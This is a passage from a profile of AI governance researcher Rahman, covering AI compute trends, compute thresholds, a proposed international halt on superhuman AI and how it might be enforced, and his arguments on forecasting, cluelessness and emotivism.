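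All these shares are based on an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The dataset included about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and a single new entry could shift the totals noticeably. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether that was real. The growth in company ownership is a much more reliable finding, because it is large and the data probably understate it, since companies disclose less than governments do. The owner of a supercomputer is also not always its user. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns the original Colossus, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

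Growth has since been faster than the paper projected. The paper's projection for June 2026 was a leading system with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but Meta's Prometheus site already had about 760,000 in late May. By November Colossus 2 had 1.5 million, more than the projection for June 2027. Epoch AI found that the record number of H100-equivalents had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with nine months in the paper. The figures are not fully comparable, because the newer ones count whole data centres, which can serve several customers at once. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

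Epoch's coverage of data centres has also improved. In September 2026 its records included 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. They now cover China in more detail, including Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That figure compares two sites and is not an estimate of the gap between China and the United States.

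## His public arguments on AI governance, forecasting and ethics

At MIRI, Rahman has argued for an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until developers can build it safely. On the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, he has also defended views on forecasting, acting under deep uncertainty, and whether moral claims can be true.

### Compute thresholds and the proposed agreement

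Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and computation needed to train it. Its main legal tool so far is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53, a 2025 California law, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold now in force according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one.

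Compute thresholds are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but they go out of date as algorithms improve. At the median rate in the 2024 study of algorithmic progress that Rahman co-wrote, in about 28 months developers could match a model just over California's threshold today using only about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the law would not cover the new model.

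The agreement that Rahman's MIRI colleagues proposed in 2025 goes much further than either law. Countries would stop risky development of superhuman AI, and owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. For comparison, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor the registered clusters.

Rahman backed the proposal in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), where he called it "impressively well-thought out and thorough". He thinks that AI is advancing so fast that only worldwide cooperation can deal with the risks, and that one cheat could set off a race in which everyone neglects safety. He also thinks countries are more likely to sign an agreement if they trust it to catch cheats. Most of the post is about enforcement, with little on why superhuman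 AI would be dangerous. States would locate and track most existing AI chips at the start, protect and reward whistleblowers, and allow American and Chinese inspections of suspicious sites. He argues that a large secret operation would need many technicians, any of whom might report it.

His research at MIRI is on the same problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers might evade compute rules by spreading a training run over separate sites, so the rules need further safeguards, such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

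He also wrote a paper with Sabiha Tajdari on detecting AI training disguised as other work. Under the proposed agreement, owners could still use powerful chips for physics simulations, graphics or running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell these uses from training. Chips use memory and power differently when they train a model. According to MIRI, the classifier Rahman and Tajdari built detects training from measurements of these differences, without reading the data on the chip. Rival states might accept such monitoring even if they would refuse to show inspectors their code.

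### Objections to a halt

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects that AI compute is "just distributed computing". He argues that states could govern it as a general capability only with total control of the world's distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. It also warns that frontier training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

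Rahman's post for MIRI suggests an answer, though it doesn't mention Mueller. The agreement only has to make very large training runs hard to hide, which takes far less than control of all computing. States would track specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and anyone cheating would have to hide a great many of them from inspectors, foreign intelligence agencies and their own staff. This answer is good as long as dangerous models need a great many chips, but it gets weaker as better methods reduce the compute required.

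In a comment from his older LessWrong account, Rahman once called a scenario named "Successful Treaty" impossible as written. He argued that there was too much money to be made from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across most subjects. He wrote that someone would eventually be able to build AGI with slightly more hardware than a gaming laptop, and that nobody could then stop everyone from building it. His profile lists the comment below a notice for a 2021 meetup, so he probably wrote it that year or earlier.

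The 2026 post doesn't mention this older objection. The two positions are compatible if states act early and slow algorithmic progress, and Rahman's colleagues at MIRI are working on both. Peter Barnett has written about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait, and Aaron Scher has written about how states could check that others are obeying limits on AI research. But ideas are easier to hide than hardware, and limits on research are a much greater burden on a country than a register of chips.

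Nora Belrose made a different objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 forum essay. She argued that safety researchers need real systems to study. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and MIRI, then the leading group in theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. A commenter complained that she had assumed a temporary pause in a few countries, when its supporters wanted a step towards stronger international regulation, but this doesn't affect her point about research. That point is weaker now because researchers have very capable models to study, and the MIRI agreement would let them keep running those models. They would still miss any problems that appear only in stronger ones.

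Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked with Rahman on the study of algorithmic progress, have taken the opposite course and left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. All three knew Epoch's figures on how fast AI was improving. Whether to speed up AI development or hold it back also depends on how dangerous the resulting systems would be and how much good automation would do, which Epoch's databases don't measure.

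### When a missed prediction counts against a forecaster

On the EA Forum, Rahman responded to criticism of forecasters by arguing that failing to foresee one event does not make someone unreliable about others. He wrote that a climate scientist who fails to predict a mass shooting is not therefore bad at predicting the climate. He also imagined a thousand climate scientists who forecast the climate a century ahead and die in an earthquake. Their deaths would be no reason to doubt their climate models, because the models did not cover earthquakes.

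A missed event is evidence against a model only if a bad model was more likely to miss it than a good one. A good climate model is no better than a bad one at predicting shootings, so Rahman is right about his example. His argument applies less to people who forecast by judgement, as many who write about AI risk do. Someone with poor judgement about institutions and incentives will tend to miss events in several subjects, so a bad miss in a related subject is some evidence against their other forecasts.

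By the same reasoning, it is fair to judge a model by its errors on the subject it was built to forecast. In a study of training costs, Rahman and his co-authors forecast a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027, which was probably too cautious.

### Cluelessness

Rahman tends to compare causes by their scale. When a forum user predicted that AI partners would harm society about as much as social media had, he replied that social media was hardly a problem by the standards of effective altruism. He wrote that even if all the disputed findings about teenagers' mental health were true, social media would matter much less than neglected diseases.

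The argument from cluelessness challenges comparisons like this one. It is directed against impartial consequentialism, the view that people should judge actions by their total effects on everyone, including people in the far future. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* summarises an influential version by the philosopher James Lenman. He argues that an adequate ethical theory has to guide people, and that consequentialism cannot, because nobody knows the long-run effects of their actions and so nobody knows what it gives them reason to do.

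Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, later divided the problem into simple and complex cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, people have no more reason to expect good unforeseen effects than bad ones, so these cancel out and people can decide by the effects they foresee. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Malaria nets, for example, save lives but also affect the size of the population, and the consequences over centuries could be good or bad. Andreas Mogensen and Anthony DiGiovanni have since pressed the argument against effective altruism more generally. DiGiovanni's essays were the subject of the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, which had an essay competition and up to $2,000 in prizes for comments.

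Rahman was replying to an essay about kicking a puppy. The cruelty might outrage an onlooker, who then works harder on AI safety and helps to prevent human extinction. That is far-fetched, but so are the stories in which the kick does long-run harm, and the essay's narrator can't tell whether the expected value is positive or negative. (Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability.)

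Rahman answered that it is still slightly negative. Suppose the kick has an expected value of −5 before anyone considers the far future. Cluelessness doesn't change that to 0, he wrote, but to −5 ± 1,000,000, and puppy-kicking keeps its place in the ranking of actions. His reasoning has three premises:

1. People can give probabilities to long-run effects, however unsure they are.
2. If those effects average out to zero, the foreseeable effects decide.
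3. If they don't, people should add the average to the foreseeable effects and act on the total.

Given the first premise, the other two follow from ordinary expected value theory. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* likewise holds that huge but invisible stakes don't invalidate ordinary judgements of expected value. It adds that consequentialism could be true even if they did, because what matters doesn't depend on whether people can keep track of it.

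Greaves and later writers question the first premise. If the long-run effect of the kick will be either +1,000,000 or −1,000,000, and the good outcome has a probability of exactly 50%, the expected value is −5, as Rahman says. At 50.1% it is +1,995, and kicking the puppy is the better choice. At 49.9% it is −2,005. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between these probabilities.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities therefore think a reasonable person should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. On a common version of this view, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Judged by total consequences, kicking the puppy is then neither better nor worse than leaving it alone. Rahman's "± 1,000,000" is a spread around a known average, but his opponents think there is no single average.

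Rahman has considered this reply. He wrote that even if the expected value is a range, people should act on the probability-weighted average of that range. But this assumes that they can assign probabilities to the values within it, which his opponents deny.

He would do better to defend precise probabilities directly. One contributor to the forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that even very wide ranges lie between 0 and 1 and that people's average estimates will differ between problems. The contributor adds that complex cluelessness would seem to apply to self-interested choices too, yet nobody concludes that they may as well walk into the road without looking. The road is a poor comparison because the effects of being hit by a car are immediate and well understood.

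There is also a good argument on the other side. If someone thought two charities were exactly equal in expected value, an extra dollar donated to either one should make them prefer it. Few people would let a dollar settle a question about the next thousand years, which suggests that they never thought the charities were exactly equal.

Rahman's opponents also say that unknown effects are unlikely to balance perfectly. He replied that anyone who knows which way their estimates are biased should correct them, and is then no longer clueless. But a person can know that a coin is bent without knowing which side it favours. The original disagreement applies to this coin too, since someone who accepts Rahman's first premise would put the chance of heads at 50%, while a defender of imprecise probabilities would give a range.

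Rahman has another argument that doesn't depend on precise probabilities. If cluelessness is true, no action is better than any other, so a person loses nothing by taking whatever action they ought to prefer if it is false. They should therefore keep acting as before, however likely they think cluelessness is.

This works for someone who cares only about total consequences, although if cluelessness is true, it makes carrying on permissible without giving any reason to do so. It fails for anyone with other values, because when total consequences give no guidance, they can act on kindness to people nearby or a duty to keep promises instead, and might leave work on the far future to help people today.

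Rahman replies that cluelessness would undermine those values as well. For all anyone knows, he argues, telling the truth will cause more dishonesty elsewhere in the universe, so perhaps people ought to lie. This is the weakest part of his case, because it treats honesty as a quantity to maximise, and someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself doesn't need to consider how much other people lie.

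### Moral claims and the morality particles

Rahman is an emotivist, meaning he thinks moral claims express the speaker's attitudes and are neither true nor false. He defended this view on LessWrong in a long exchange with Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, the problem of keeping AI systems open to correction.

*Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism* distinguishes emotivism from error theory, which holds that moral claims describe the world and are all false. Emotivism also differs from relativism, which Rahman rejects and which makes moral truth depend on a person's or a culture's attitudes. In *Normativity*, Parfit explains that emotivists take the claim that something matters to be an expression of the speaker's concern. An emotivist can still campaign for a treaty, since people can want to prevent a catastrophe without thinking that the wish is true.

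Rahman asked moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are objectively true, for any evidence of their view. As an example of what would change his mind, he invented "weakly interacting moral particles", a play on the weakly interacting massive particles that some physicists think make up dark matter. These would gather around people who act well and leave those who act badly. If physicists found that murderers lose their particles, that observation would support the claim that murder is wrong. Rahman says such evidence would be enough to refute him, but that he would accept other kinds too.

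Harms saw a contradiction. If moral claims are not the kind of thing that can be true, no discovery could make them true. If the particles could make them true, then moral claims can be true, and they would seem to be false if the particles don't exist.

Rahman first answered that it is not impossible for moral claims to be true or false, but that there is no evidence that they can be, and that finding the particles would convince him that they can. When Harms pressed him, he said that the particles would show some moral claims to be true, but that without them there is no way to assess any moral claim, so all of them remain neither true nor false. He also tried stating his view without addressing what kind of thing moral claims are. He wrote that no moral claims are true or false, though some might be in another universe, and that there is no evidence that people live in such a universe.

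These answers rest on a confusion between having a truth value and having evidence. Whether a sentence can be true depends on what it means, not on whether there is evidence for it. For example, Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, although nobody will ever find out which.

Rahman could say instead that the discovery would change the meaning of "wrong", and people would start using it for acts that drive the particles away. That would preserve emotivism as an account of current moral language, but the particles would no longer be evidence for any current moral claim. Or he could compare moral claims to "the present king of France is bald". The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that this sentence is neither true nor false because France has no king, though it would be one or the other if France had one. The comparison fits Rahman's remarks about other universes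 well, but it treats moral claims as failed descriptions, which is closer to error theory than to emotivism.

Harms also asked him to define morality without using any moral words. Rahman described it as judging conduct from a standpoint that people present as independent of what the actor wants, what society accepts and what will be rewarded or punished. He added that moral labels supposedly do more than predict consequences. Harms pointed out that the particles are only a consequence. Rahman allowed that his definition might need adjusting, but argued that the particles would respond to an act's moral status. If pleasure were the only good, for example, hitting someone would usually repel the particles, while hitting a masochist who enjoyed it would attract them.

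But an observer would see only that the particles' behavior correlates with pleasure and pain, and realists and anti-realists could still disagree about whether that made anything wrong. Another commenter imagined particles whose behavior matched most of traditional morality but also enforced racial separation. Rahman replied that such a discovery would be evidence for a moral claim and would prove his position wrong. His answer is consistent, but most people would conclude that the particles' behavior did not correspond to morality.

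The demand for evidence has problems of its own. Asked whether there is evidence for mathematics, Rahman said that anyone can test 1 + 1 = 2 by putting two objects together and counting them. Harms joked that he had put a wolf and a hare in a pen and ended up with one wolf. Nobody would conclude from this that arithmetic is false, only that addition was the wrong model for the pen. A realist can claim that observations likewise bear on how people apply moral truths but don't refute them.

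Rahman treats the number of philosophy professors who are moral realists as indirect evidence, and allows a small probability that he is mistaken. He gives little weight to moral intuitions, which he thinks evolution explains. When a commenter mentioned Derek Parfit's answer to that evolutionary argument in *On What Matters*, Rahman said he hadn't read it but was fairly sure it was wrong, and offered to read it.

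Harms bases his own case for realism on game theory, the mathematics of how agents should choose when the results depend on one another's choices. In the problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. Nothing forces the traveller to pay once they arrive, but people who would refuse are left behind. Harms concludes that people should repay debts in real situations like this one, and he calls that an objective moral fact. Rahman replies that "should" here means only that repaying is in their interest.

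Harms has a better example in fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Harms argues that a nine-to-one split is unfair regardless of what the players want, what the law says or whether the offer succeeds, because it departs from the split that ideal reasoners would agree on. He thinks this meets every condition in Rahman's definition. An anti-realist could accept that the split has this mathematical property and still deny that anyone ought to care about it. Harms would then have to show that the property gives people a reason to be fair even when they gain nothing by it.
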